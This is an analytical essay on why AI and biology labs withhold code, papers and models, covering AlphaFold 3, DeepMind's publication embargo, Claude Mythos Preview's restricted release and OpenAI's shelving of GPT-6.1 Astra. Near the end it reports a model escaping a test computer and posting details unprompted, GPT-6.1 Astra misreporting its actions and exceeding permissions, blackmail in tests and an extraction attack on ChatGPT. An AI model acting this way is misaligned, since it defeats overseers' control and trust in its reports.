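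Two weeks later *Nature* updated its record of the paper. In *Addendum*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) announced the release of the inference code, which runs a trained model. The addendum does not mention the weights or the training code. Academics could now test the paper's claims about new molecules, but drug companies competing with Isomorphic still had no permission to use the model.

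By then other groups were rebuilding AlphaFold 3. AlQuraishi's team had begun work on its version, OpenFold3, from the published pseudocode soon after the paper appeared. In 2025, a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released an open-source model, Boltz-2, which can also predict how strongly a possible drug binds to a protein, a capability the AlphaFold 3 paper does not claim. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, reprinted from *Nature*'s news service, reports that models based on AlphaFold 3 have come close to matching its performance.

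These copies limit what withholding could have achieved, whether the motive was safety or commercial advantage. If the weights had been dangerous, the paper would still have helped any skilled and well-funded team to build an equally dangerous model within a year or two. Isomorphic's commercial lead was temporary for the same reason. Five drug companies have joined together to train OpenFold3 on their private data without revealing it to one another, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. Only about 2% of the protein structures in public databases include a molecule with drug-like properties, and drug companies have thousands more such structures. Excluding companies from AlphaFold 3 gave them a reason to support OpenFold3, and their data could make it better than AlphaFold 3 for designing drugs.

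### IsoDDE, described outside a journal

On 10 February 2026 Isomorphic announced a successor to AlphaFold 3, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE). It released a 27-page technical report, outside any journal, that describes what the system can do but includes very little about how it works. Isomorphic Labs (2026) claims that IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest part of a public benchmark, where the structures are unlike those in the training data. It also reports that, on a set of 334 antibody structures, IsoDDE makes high-quality predictions 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as often as Boltz-2.

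Isomorphic did not offer outsiders a server, and its announcement gives no safety reason for keeping the system private. Max Jaderberg, the company's president, told *Nature*'s reporter that the advance came from combining computing power, data and algorithms, a description that fits almost any AI model. Scientific American reports that the company has no plans to reveal more. AlQuraishi called the system "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4", but added that "we know nothing of the details".

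Without those details, experts disagree about what caused the improvement. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at the drug company Takeda, pointed out that Isomorphic had tried to get access to other companies' private structures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement comes from extra data. Gabriele Corso, who helped develop Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential, because his own team is still improving its results with public data. A fuller report could have settled the question and shown academics whether they can catch up.

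### What the journal's name was worth

The developers could have announced AlphaFold 3 in a company report in 2024, and they had already previewed some results on their website. Publishing in *Nature* gave them peer review, or at least the reputation of having passed it, for claims that few outsiders could test. This would have helped Isomorphic, a young company seeking staff, investors and partners, although it was already using the model with some drug companies when the paper appeared.

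The paper also secured priority. A rival model that handles many kinds of molecules, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, appeared in *Science* in 2024, and Abramson and colleagues described it as "developed concurrently with the present work". *Nature* had received their paper in December 2023 and accepted it at the end of April. If the editors had insisted on code that the companies were not ready to release, publication could have been delayed by months. Hill and Stein found a modest penalty for coming second in structural biology.

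In return, the developers had to explain their method. The pseudocode gave rivals a good start on building models that drug companies can now use instead of AlphaFold 3. Isomorphic would have had to reveal at least as much about IsoDDE to publish it in a good journal, and after the 2024 protest the editors would probably have demanded the code too.

By 2026, the company also had less to gain from publishing in a journal. DeepMind's work on AlphaFold 2 had won a share of a Nobel Prize, and Isomorphic had agreements with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth billions of pounds. Partners that large can presumably ask to see the system work on their own molecules, which is better evidence than a published paper. Public benchmarks and open models such as Boltz-2 let scientists see how large the claimed improvement was, though they couldn't check it. *Nature*'s news service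 covered the report anyway, and Isomorphic's announcement ends with a citation for other researchers to copy into their papers. The company therefore got press coverage, citations and some claim to priority without peer review.

IsoDDE gives some support to *Nature*'s defence of its decision. The editors feared that companies would publish outside journals, and when Isomorphic did so in 2026, it disclosed much less. Researchers can't rebuild IsoDDE from that report, although they could rebuild AlphaFold 3 from the 2024 paper. But *Nature*'s exception did not persuade Isomorphic to keep publishing in journals. The editors may also have conceded more than they needed to, because the developers agreed soon after a public protest to release the weights. *Nature* could have asked for the same promise, with a date, before accepting the paper.

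### A commercial motive in plain view

The five questions are easier to answer for AlphaFold 3 than for GPT-2 because the developers stated a commercial motive themselves. *Nature* gave the safety reason after people had complained, and the company, which had assessed the danger, did not repeat that reason. Skipper's remark is therefore poor evidence that anyone withheld the code for fear of misuse.

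By withholding the code, DeepMind lost some goodwill and the improvements that outsiders might have made to it. It lost little else, since scientists could use the server for free and still had to cite the paper. It also gave up little with the academic release, because the terms kept the model from Isomorphic's competitors. Keeping IsoDDE private sacrifices more scientific influence, because nobody outside can build on it, but Isomorphic has evidently decided that the commercial lead is worth more.

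The limit on small molecules is easier to explain as protection for Isomorphic's drug business than as a safety measure. It could have served a safety purpose, since the 2022 drug-design article had shown that similar software could propose poisons, and someone with bad intentions might want to test such molecules on a model like AlphaFold 3. But Griffin and colleagues mention only viral sequences as something the server would block, and six months later academics could run molecules of their choice on their own computers.

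When the companies released the weights, they announced a change in access but not in safeguards. The terms also treated academic and commercial users differently. A developer worried about misuse might also have checked applicants' identities and purposes, but it would have had little reason to exclude an established drug company while accepting an academic it didn't know.

DeepMind consulted more than 50 experts about biosecurity, who advised it privately, and its own Responsibility & Safety Council reviewed the assessment. This is more than many developers do, but it is not an independent check. Initial checks of the accuracy claims were weaker because a reviewer could not run the model. Later tests found that AlphaFold 3 can struggle with structures unlike those in its training data, which is a serious weakness in a tool for discovering new drugs. Isomorphic now cites that weakness to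 show how much better IsoDDE is, but outsiders cannot check IsoDDE for similar faults.

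## Google DeepMind's rules on which papers may appear

On 1 April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who said the aim was to protect the company's lead in AI. The company therefore has a commercial reason not to publish, while its researchers want credit for their work. The developers of AlphaFold 3 withheld the code but published a paper. If an employer withholds the paper too, outsiders may never learn that there was a result.

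### Six months of silence

DeepMind introduced a six-month embargo on publishing generative AI papers that it considers "strategic". Researchers must also obtain several approvals before publishing, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocks some papers altogether, including those that contain sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, or compare it unfavourably with competitors.

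Google had already seen rivals profit from research it published. In 2017 eight of its researchers published the transformer, a design for AI models that OpenAI then used for its GPT series. In *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, Márquez quotes a current DeepMind researcher who could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today. The embargo looks like a formal version of Jeff Dean's 2023 policy of putting products before papers.

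A fixed-length embargo makes more sense as protection against competitors than as protection against misuse. Six months gives a product team time to use an idea before competitors read about it. A dangerous method would still be just as dangerous then, unless someone had used the time to prepare a defence.

Blocking unfavourable comparisons harms readers more than delaying a new method. Suppose DeepMind's researchers complete 100 comparisons with rival models and Gemini wins half of them. If the company publishes 45 of the 50 wins but only 15 of the losses, readers will see Gemini win 45 times out of 60, or 75%. They would get the wrong impression even if every published paper were accurate.

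DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed, according to ITdaily. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the company said it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. The company also said that it still shares hundreds of papers a year, according to TipRanks' *Google’s DeepMind Tightens AI Research Release amid AI Competition*.

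This reply and the complaint could both be true, since a lab can publish hundreds of papers and still withhold the 20 that would help its rivals most. The scientists were anonymous, and some may have resented delays to their own work. But the company did not dispute that it had changed the rules, so the disagreement is mainly about why it changed them and how widely they apply.

### The paper on a weakness in ChatGPT

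DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. The work included a paper on a security weakness in ChatGPT. ITdaily reports that the company blocked such papers to avoid appearing "hostile".

The story doesn't rule out a commercial motive. A company that wanted only to beat OpenAI would have been glad to publish this paper, but a company may also have a commercial reason not to embarrass its rival. OpenAI could respond with a paper about Gemini's flaws, leaving customers with less trust in both products. The story also makes the scientists a little more believable, because people who merely wanted to accuse Google of promoting itself would have had no reason to mention it.

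DeepMind gave a different account of how it handles such research. It continues to publish security findings under a responsible disclosure policy, according to the news summary *DeepMind Tightens AI Research Publication Controls*. Under such a policy, a delay would give OpenAI time to fix the flaw and protect ChatGPT's users.

Responsible disclosure ends in publication, so it can explain a delay but not a permanent block. DeepMind's policy would be a good explanation if the paper appeared soon after OpenAI repaired the weakness. If the paper still did not appear after the repair, the fear of seeming hostile would be a better explanation. Outsiders can't tell which happened without knowing which paper was involved.

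DeepMind researchers had already published a paper of this kind, in which they made ChatGPT reproduce more than 10,000 passages of its training data at a cost of $200. When 404 Media reported on the paper and tried the published attack, ChatGPT refused the request, which suggests that OpenAI had blocked at least that version.

Google's security staff have also published in a less confrontational way. According to Google Cloud, they found and fixed flaws in Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI applications, and then found similar flaws at "another large cloud provider". They reported these privately to the provider and published details of the flaws in Google's platform. DeepMind could have handled a weakness shared by ChatGPT and Gemini in the same way, although it would have had to admit that Gemini was affected.

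### What a delay costs the researcher

Researchers need papers to get their next job, and one of the *Financial Times*'s sources called a ban on publishing a "career killer". An embargo is less serious. Suppose being beaten by a rival reduces a paper's citations by about 20%, as Hill and Stein found in structural biology. A six-month embargo would then reduce a paper's expected citations by 2% if the chance of being beaten during it is 10%, and by 12% if the chance is 60%.

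AI researchers may lose more than biologists when another group publishes first, because AI methods go out of date quickly. A six-month delay can also matter a great deal to someone who is looking for a job. Still, "career killer" describes DeepMind blocking a paper permanently better than it describes a delay, and a researcher who submits a paper for review may not know which to expect.

Nicholas Carlini, who studies the security of AI models, made a similar complaint under his own name four weeks before the newspaper's report. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that he was leaving after seven years because DeepMind's leadership had made it considerably harder to get papers approved. He had kept publishing only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say". He believes that research on security flaws should be open by default, and that papers should contain neither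 publicity nor legalistic hedging. The second belief suggests that he disagreed with the leadership about the wording of papers as well as their timing.

Carlini kept the details of his complaints private, so readers can't judge whether DeepMind had a good safety reason for delaying any particular paper. But he had little to gain by inventing the dispute, and he praised his colleagues and immediate managers.

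He moved to Anthropic after more than 20 hours of conversations with its staff. He believes the company keeps its product work private but publishes safety research, because it does not think safety should be a competitive advantage. He acknowledged that he had received special treatment and that other researchers might not get the same assurances. Researchers with few papers have to accept the employer's rules, and will then find it harder to build the reputation that lets well-known researchers bargain over publication before accepting a job.

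DeepMind's contracts may also have discouraged former employees from describing such disputes. In October 2026, two people who had resigned over Google's military work disclosed that their British contracts banned them from criticising the company for life. Google told staff that it would not enforce the ban against people who leave, and it dropped the lifelong term for new employees but did not change existing contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility".

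British law overrides such a clause when a worker reports a crime or a danger to health and safety, among other things. A complaint that DeepMind had blocked an unflattering comparison of chatbots might not qualify. Former employees may therefore have stayed silent even if they objected to the publication rules.

### Who left, and why

If the rules made DeepMind less attractive to researchers, more of them would probably leave. Nolan reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at 10 companies. DeepMind hired about 12 such employees for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2022–23 it accounted for 49% of such hiring across Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but by 2025–26 its share was only 18.6%. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said the decline coincided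 with the tighter publication rules.

Part of the fall in the ratio of hires to departures could have happened without any change in how researchers felt. DeepMind's research and engineering staff grew by about 27% a year, roughly doubling over the period. If DeepMind had kept hiring the same number of people and losing the same proportion of its staff each year, departures would have doubled and the ratio would have fallen from 12 to 6. The further fall to 2 means that DeepMind hired fewer people, lost a larger proportion of its staff, or both.

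Zeki's comparison also begins too early to isolate the effect of the embargo. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and began organising the combined lab around Gemini. A former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined a research lab "suddenly" had to build products. Some of them would probably have left even if they could have published everything they wrote.

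Contracts also make the timing of departures harder to interpret. DeepMind required some senior researchers to take a year of paid leave before joining a competitor, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). A researcher who resigned over the embargo in spring 2025 might therefore not have joined a competitor until 2026.

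Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, so at least 60% chose companies that also have commercial secrets to protect. Carlini joined Anthropic in order to publish, but this motive is unlikely to explain most of the moves. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, based on an interview with DeepMind's co-founder, describes a general tendency for AI companies to keep private what they might once have shared.

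Specialists in language models and systems that combine text with images or sound made up 19.2% of the staff who left DeepMind and 15.6% of those who joined. DeepMind gained staff in robotics and in machine learning for science. This pattern is consistent with the embargo on generative AI papers prompting departures, but rivals are also keenest to hire generative AI specialists.

Five current and former employees gave Nolan other reasons for the departures: large cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Fortune (2026) reported in August that three missed deadlines for the Gemini 3.5 Pro model and a dispute over defence contracts had also caused tension. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), a former researcher gives the weak restrictions on military use in Google's contracts as the reason for leaving.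 In June, Fortune (2026) thought money was an unlikely explanation for the departures of John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, and Noam Shazeer, a leader of the Gemini project, as both were probably rich already.

A better test would compare how often generative-AI researchers and roboticists left before and after the rules changed, and account for what rivals had offered each group. Until someone does this, Carlini's account and the anonymous interviews are better evidence than Zeki's figures that the rules drove some researchers away. Nobody knows how many left for that reason.

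### Google in 2020 and OpenAI in 2025

In late 2020, before ChatGPT existed, Google managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, to withdraw a paper or remove the names of its Google authors. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* discussed the risks of large language models, including the energy they use and the prejudices they learn from text on the web. Gebru objected and set conditions for staying. Google treated this as a resignation, but she said the company had fired her.

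Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, said that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before the deadline and had ignored relevant research. Google defended its decision on grounds of quality and procedure and did not claim that the paper was dangerous. Google also had an interest in the subject, because its search engine had used a language model since 2019. A conference accepted the paper, which appeared in March 2021. The acceptance suggests that the paper met the usual academic standard, but not that Dean's objections were insincere.

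OpenAI has had similar disputes. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing an AI safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. When Miles Brundage left OpenAI, Fortune (2024) recalled this dispute and noted that he was not the first person there to have trouble over research he wanted to publish.

In 2025, four people told *WIRED* that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on how AI could harm the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two people leaving its economic research team. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reproduces the start of the *WIRED* report. Tom Cunningham, an economist who left in September, wrote to colleagues that the team was torn between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according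 to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

OpenAI answered that it had only widened the team's scope. Its statement, quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, said that the team's "rigorous analysis" helps the public understand how AI affects the economy, including where it causes disruption. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects. But he argued that because OpenAI also puts AI into the world, people expect it to take responsibility for the outcomes and "build the solutions".

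Kwon's argument may be sincere, and a company that warns of job losses without proposing a remedy will certainly be asked for one. But in practice, such a policy would delay bad news until there was a solution, while good news could appear at once. OpenAI did not offer a safety justification, and one would be hard to construct because a study of unemployment gives an attacker nothing to use. The accusation against OpenAI is less specific than the one against Google in 2020. The sources described a growing reluctance to publish, whereas Gebru could point to a particular paper that outsiders later read.

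### Why safety findings stay inside a laboratory

A company's motives are harder to judge when the unpublished research is about safety. In a 2024 open letter reported by Verdict, current and former employees of OpenAI and DeepMind wrote that AI companies have "substantial non-public information" about their systems' limitations, the adequacy of their safeguards and the risks of different harms. Some of this information could help people misuse the systems. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues observe in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that publication policies are hard to design because research findings can contribute to catastrophic risks.

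*On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay based partly on conversations with staff at the labs, suggests that lack of time and the modest size of many results probably account for most unpublished safety work. A lab may also keep a safety test private so that its details don't end up in the text used to train later models, because a model that has learned the test can pass it without being any safer.

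The essay also considers selfish reasons. A company can sell reliability to business customers, and it loses that advantage if competitors copy its safeguards. Publishing evidence that its own model misbehaves can bring bad press or stricter regulation. Anthropic attracted hostile headlines in 2025 after it described tests in which its model Claude resorted to blackmail, while companies that published no such tests avoided them. The essay cites a study that found similar behavior among makers of self-driving cars, where competition already makes companies reluctant to share crash data.

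Companies can have self-interested reasons to publish too. A serious accident at one company could frighten customers away from all of them, so each has some reason to share safety research that helps its rivals avoid one. Good safety papers also attract recruits, as Carlini's move to Anthropic illustrates.

Practice seems to vary within companies as well as between them. Two Anthropic researchers told the essay's author that staff could mostly publish what they liked, but that teams weighed a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it. A former OpenAI policy researcher said that publishing needed a growing number of approvals and that it was "much harder" to publish a problem without a solution. Kwon told the economists something similar. Another former employee said that OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling very capable future systems, had mostly been free to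 publish. These are a few people's recollections, and some may be out of date.

### Signs an outsider could look for

A lab that withholds a safety finding because it is dangerous can still share it privately with competitors, government testers or the company whose product is affected. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, exists partly to enable such exchanges. A lab protecting a commercial advantage would not want to tell its competitors. If the recipients confirmed that the lab had shared the finding, outsiders would have some evidence of why the lab withheld it from publication, without seeing the finding itself.

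A company could also publish how many papers it delayed or blocked each year and for what kind of reason, without revealing their contents. If it blocked 30% of the comparisons in which its own model did worse than others and 2% of those in which it did better, fear of misuse would be unlikely to explain the difference. Researchers would have to register each comparison before they knew the result, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. Otherwise, managers could stop unfavourable studies early and leave them out of the count.

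An embargo's end date is also evidence of its purpose. If the embargo is meant to let someone repair a flaw, the paper should appear when the repair is ready, which may take three weeks or a year. If papers tend to appear just after product launches, the purpose was probably commercial.

Outsiders can already compare how quickly a company publishes good and bad news about the same model. In 2025 Google released a public preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and claimed that it beat competitors on standard tests by "meaningful margins". Three weeks later it published a six-page account of the model's safety (Fortune, 2025). British lawmakers complained that the document lacked substantial detail about outside evaluations and that Google would not confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had helped test the model. DeepMind defended its conduct. An overworked safety team could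 explain the delay, and caution could explain the omission of some test results, but naming the institutions that had tested the model would hardly have helped anyone misuse it.

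## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra: two models held back in 2026

Google DeepMind quietly tightened its rules on publishing papers, and outsiders learned of it from anonymous staff. In 2026, two of its competitors withheld whole models and publicly explained why. In April, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale, saying it was dangerously good at attacking software. In September, OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model misreported its own actions and went beyond its instructions. Both companies cited safety, and by September both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

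### What Anthropic announced in April

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic claimed that AI models could now find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported its main evidence, which was that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

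Programmers had already fixed both flaws. For many other flaws that were still unfixed, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes as proof that it had found them by April, and promised to release the details once each flaw was fixed.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Under this programme, Project Glasswing, they could use the model only for security work. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic did not plan to put the model on general sale, but it hoped to sell models of the same class once it had safeguards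 that could block their most dangerous outputs.

According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the system card ran to 244 pages and was the first Anthropic had published for a model it was not selling generally. The Decoder highlighted a Firefox browser test in which Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits (ways of using a flaw to attack), compared with two by its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the test left out some of the browser's normal defences, and that almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed. With those two flaws removed, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models.

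### A club with a waiting list

An article in Mint noted that Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, run the tests on it and would benefit if people thought it far better than any earlier model. On 6 April the company had announced annualised revenue of $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. A later Mint opinion column said the Mythos announcement had brought "a level of press coverage that money just can't buy", and mentioned reports that Anthropic was in talks to raise $30 billion at a $900 billion valuation.

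Restricting access also increased demand for the model. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners, and within days the board of an Asian bank had called in its chief executive to explain how it could join, according to *Release tension* (2026), a magazine article that calls exclusivity "a powerful marketing tool". Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that by June organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. The product would eventually cost five times as much as Opus. But a bank that believed the warning would also want the model, to find its own security flaws before somebody else did, so the demand shows that Anthropic was convincing, whatever its motive.

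The bluntest criticism came from OpenAI, whose chief revenue officer told staff in a leaked memo that Anthropic had built its strategy on "fear, restriction" and the idea that a small elite should control AI, according to the newsletter Universe of AI's summary of a CNBC report. An executive responsible for outselling Anthropic is a poor judge of its sincerity. In September, OpenAI announced that its own GPT-6 Astra had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability, and at first limited the strongest of those capabilities to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes both companies as trying to reassure investors about growth and governments about danger. OpenAI may have restricted access because it had come to share Anthropic's fears or because it had noticed how well restriction had worked.

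Warnings can also bring a company favourable laws. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers in Washington about powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies with closed models stand to benefit if their open competitors face more scrutiny. OpenAI had far less of this incentive when it withheld GPT-2 in 2019.

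It is less clear that Anthropic planned the publicity. News of Mythos had leaked before the announcement, and Gizmodo's writer considered whether the leak was a stunt. Anthropic then accidentally leaked the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, which made the writer more willing to believe that the company was that careless. Once news of Mythos had leaked, Anthropic would have had to say something about the model anyway.

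### What restriction cost Anthropic

Even at Anthropic's own price, the $100 million in credits was worth little more than a day's revenue, since the company was taking in $30 billion a year, or about $82 million a day. In June it launched a related model, Claude Fable 5, at $10 and $50 per million tokens, according to *Behold Mythos!*. At those rates the same usage would have cost $40 million. Running the model presumably cost Anthropic less than it charged.

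The sales Anthropic gave up by not offering Mythos Preview to everyone else matter more, and nobody outside the company can say how much they were worth. The column in Mint argues that Anthropic gave up real revenue, which suggests conviction. This is probably right, but many customers who could not buy Mythos Preview will have gone on buying Opus, so Anthropic lost only the difference. It may also have lacked the computing power to serve them. The OpenAI memo claimed as much, though its author had good reason to exaggerate the shortage. If the claim is true, Anthropic could not have sold a large new model to everyone in April, and limiting it to 50 organisations cost less than it appears.

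Google's participation counted in Anthropic's favour, since a competitor would not normally lend its name to another company's advertising. However, Google, Amazon and Microsoft were also going to offer Mythos Preview to participants through their own cloud services. The Linux Foundation was not selling access to the model, though Anthropic had donated $2.5 million through it. The partners' participation shows that serious organisations thought the model worth using, but it is weaker evidence that selling it to the public would have been dangerous.

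Anthropic also published things that an advertiser would normally leave out. In the first weeks, staff claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself, but when the company checked, each turned out to be smaller or different than first described. The system card also describes an early version that got out of a secured test computer after a tester told it to try, then posted details on public websites without being asked. That story could still work as hype, because journalists repeated it widely and a model that escapes sounds powerful as well as dangerous. The Mint columnist, who could not see how the story served as hype, left out the tester's instruction.

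### The British tests

The strongest outside evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, each testing a particular hacking skill. No model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025.

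AISI also ran two simulated attacks that require many steps in sequence. One is a 32-step attack on a company's office network, which AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. The other is on an industrial control system. AISI tested Mythos Preview again, using a newer version, for *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May.

| Model | Office attack completed | Average steps, out of 32 | Industrial attack completed |
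|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 | none |
| Mythos Preview, April test | 3 of 10 | 22 | none |
| Mythos Preview, May test | 6 of 10 | not stated | 3 of 10 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | about 22 | none |

These results support Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview was a clear advance on Opus 4.6 and could carry out long attacks with little help. They don't show that it could break into a well-run bank, because AISI's simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model began with access to the network. But the model was still improving when it reached the token limit for each attempt, so the scores understate what an attacker willing to use more tokens could do.

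AISI did not test the claim about thousands of flaws in every major operating system and browser. The evidence for it comes from Anthropic, its partners and the fixes that software makers publish. In June, Anthropic reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and it invited about 150 more organisations to join.

Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) quotes Anthropic's forecast, made on the day it announced Mythos, that other companies would release similar models in six to 18 months. Three weeks later, the forecast looked badly wrong. Willison (2026) noted on 30 April that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview, and that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. If the public could buy an equivalent model from OpenAI without any disaster following, it was hard to see what Anthropic was preventing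 by withholding Mythos Preview.

Part of the answer is that the comparison used an early version of Mythos Preview. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that Glasswing's members had a much stronger version, the one AISI tested in May. Even then, six completions against three is weak evidence, because if the two models were equally good, Mythos would still lead by that much nearly one time in five. Epoch AI also combined about 15 sets of tests, mostly of a model's ability to turn a known flaw into a working attack. It estimated that the April version of Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. The margins are wide (three to 13 months for Mythos Preview), but taken at face value, the estimates put OpenAI four or five months behind in late April. At the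 usual pace, it would have caught up around September. That is close to the short end of Anthropic's forecast, and OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra "critical" in September.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just handed out up to $100 million of credits for finding flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, had already used several other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than those tools. The Decoder quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, as saying that AI-written reports of flaws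 had suddenly become good about a month earlier, before Glasswing began.

Anthropic's warning about attacks is well supported, but there is only partial support for its suggestion that Mythos had a new ability to find software flaws. Epoch AI concluded that the danger was more than hype. If everyone could use such a model, software makers would have to release patches much faster to prevent a rise in successful attacks.

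### Fable 5 and the people left outside

On 9 June Anthropic launched Mythos 5 for selected partners and Fable 5, a model with stronger safeguards, for the public. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the safeguards were deliberately conservative and that Fable 5 would block some legitimate security work. By then, more than 200 companies and governments already had access to Mythos Preview. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because they now decided which security firms could use the best tools.

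The US government soon interrupted Fable 5's release by placing export controls on it. Fable was available again by the beginning of September, when Anthropic released an updated version in response to complaints about cost, data sharing and too many refusals. The suspension was the government's decision, so it isn't direct evidence of Anthropic's motives. But it does suggest that a company hurts itself by convincing people that its product is dangerous. In April Anthropic had described such capabilities as a matter of national security and offered to work with officials on them, and two months later officials were deciding when it could sell its model. However, export controls mainly keep technology from other countries, so these may have had more to do with foreign rivals than with hackers.

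*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on the AI Futures Notes blog, argues that both kinds of delay may do harm. A company that withholds a model from the public usually keeps using it to build the next one. If the model has bad goals, or serves only a few people's interests, it can pass these flaws on to its successor before outsiders have seen either model. A safety test done when the successor is ready for sale may come too late. Meanwhile, the public, other researchers and most of government judge AI by older models and underestimate what the companies have. The essay therefore recommends against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use. It adds that a limited release like Glasswing probably misses most of the benefits of a public one.

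The essay's author would have released Mythos soon after training, but is "far from confident" about that conclusion. The author accepts that public release helps criminals as well as defenders, and that withholding the model probably does reduce misuse for the next few months. Release also helps rival companies, which can use the model in their own research or train on its outputs. The author thinks this may be the greatest disadvantage of release, because it speeds up the whole field.

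Anthropic's record fits the essay's description. Its staff began using Mythos Preview six weeks before the announcement, after a 24-hour internal safety review. In August the company disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and other work. It had no plans to sell the model, but did not cite danger as the reason. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions that it trains without intending to release. AI companies evidently withhold many models for ordinary reasons and publicly cite safety for very few of them.

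### OpenAI admits a fault

On 28 September *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) attributes the decision to the model's behaviour in internal tests. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond the task it had permission for without checking with the user.

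Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. It had improved in other ways, such as stopping less often than earlier models before a job was finished. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports Jain's view that it is hard to train a model both to push through obstacles and to stay within its permissions. OpenAI plans to investigate what went wrong and keep training the underlying model for later versions of GPT-6.

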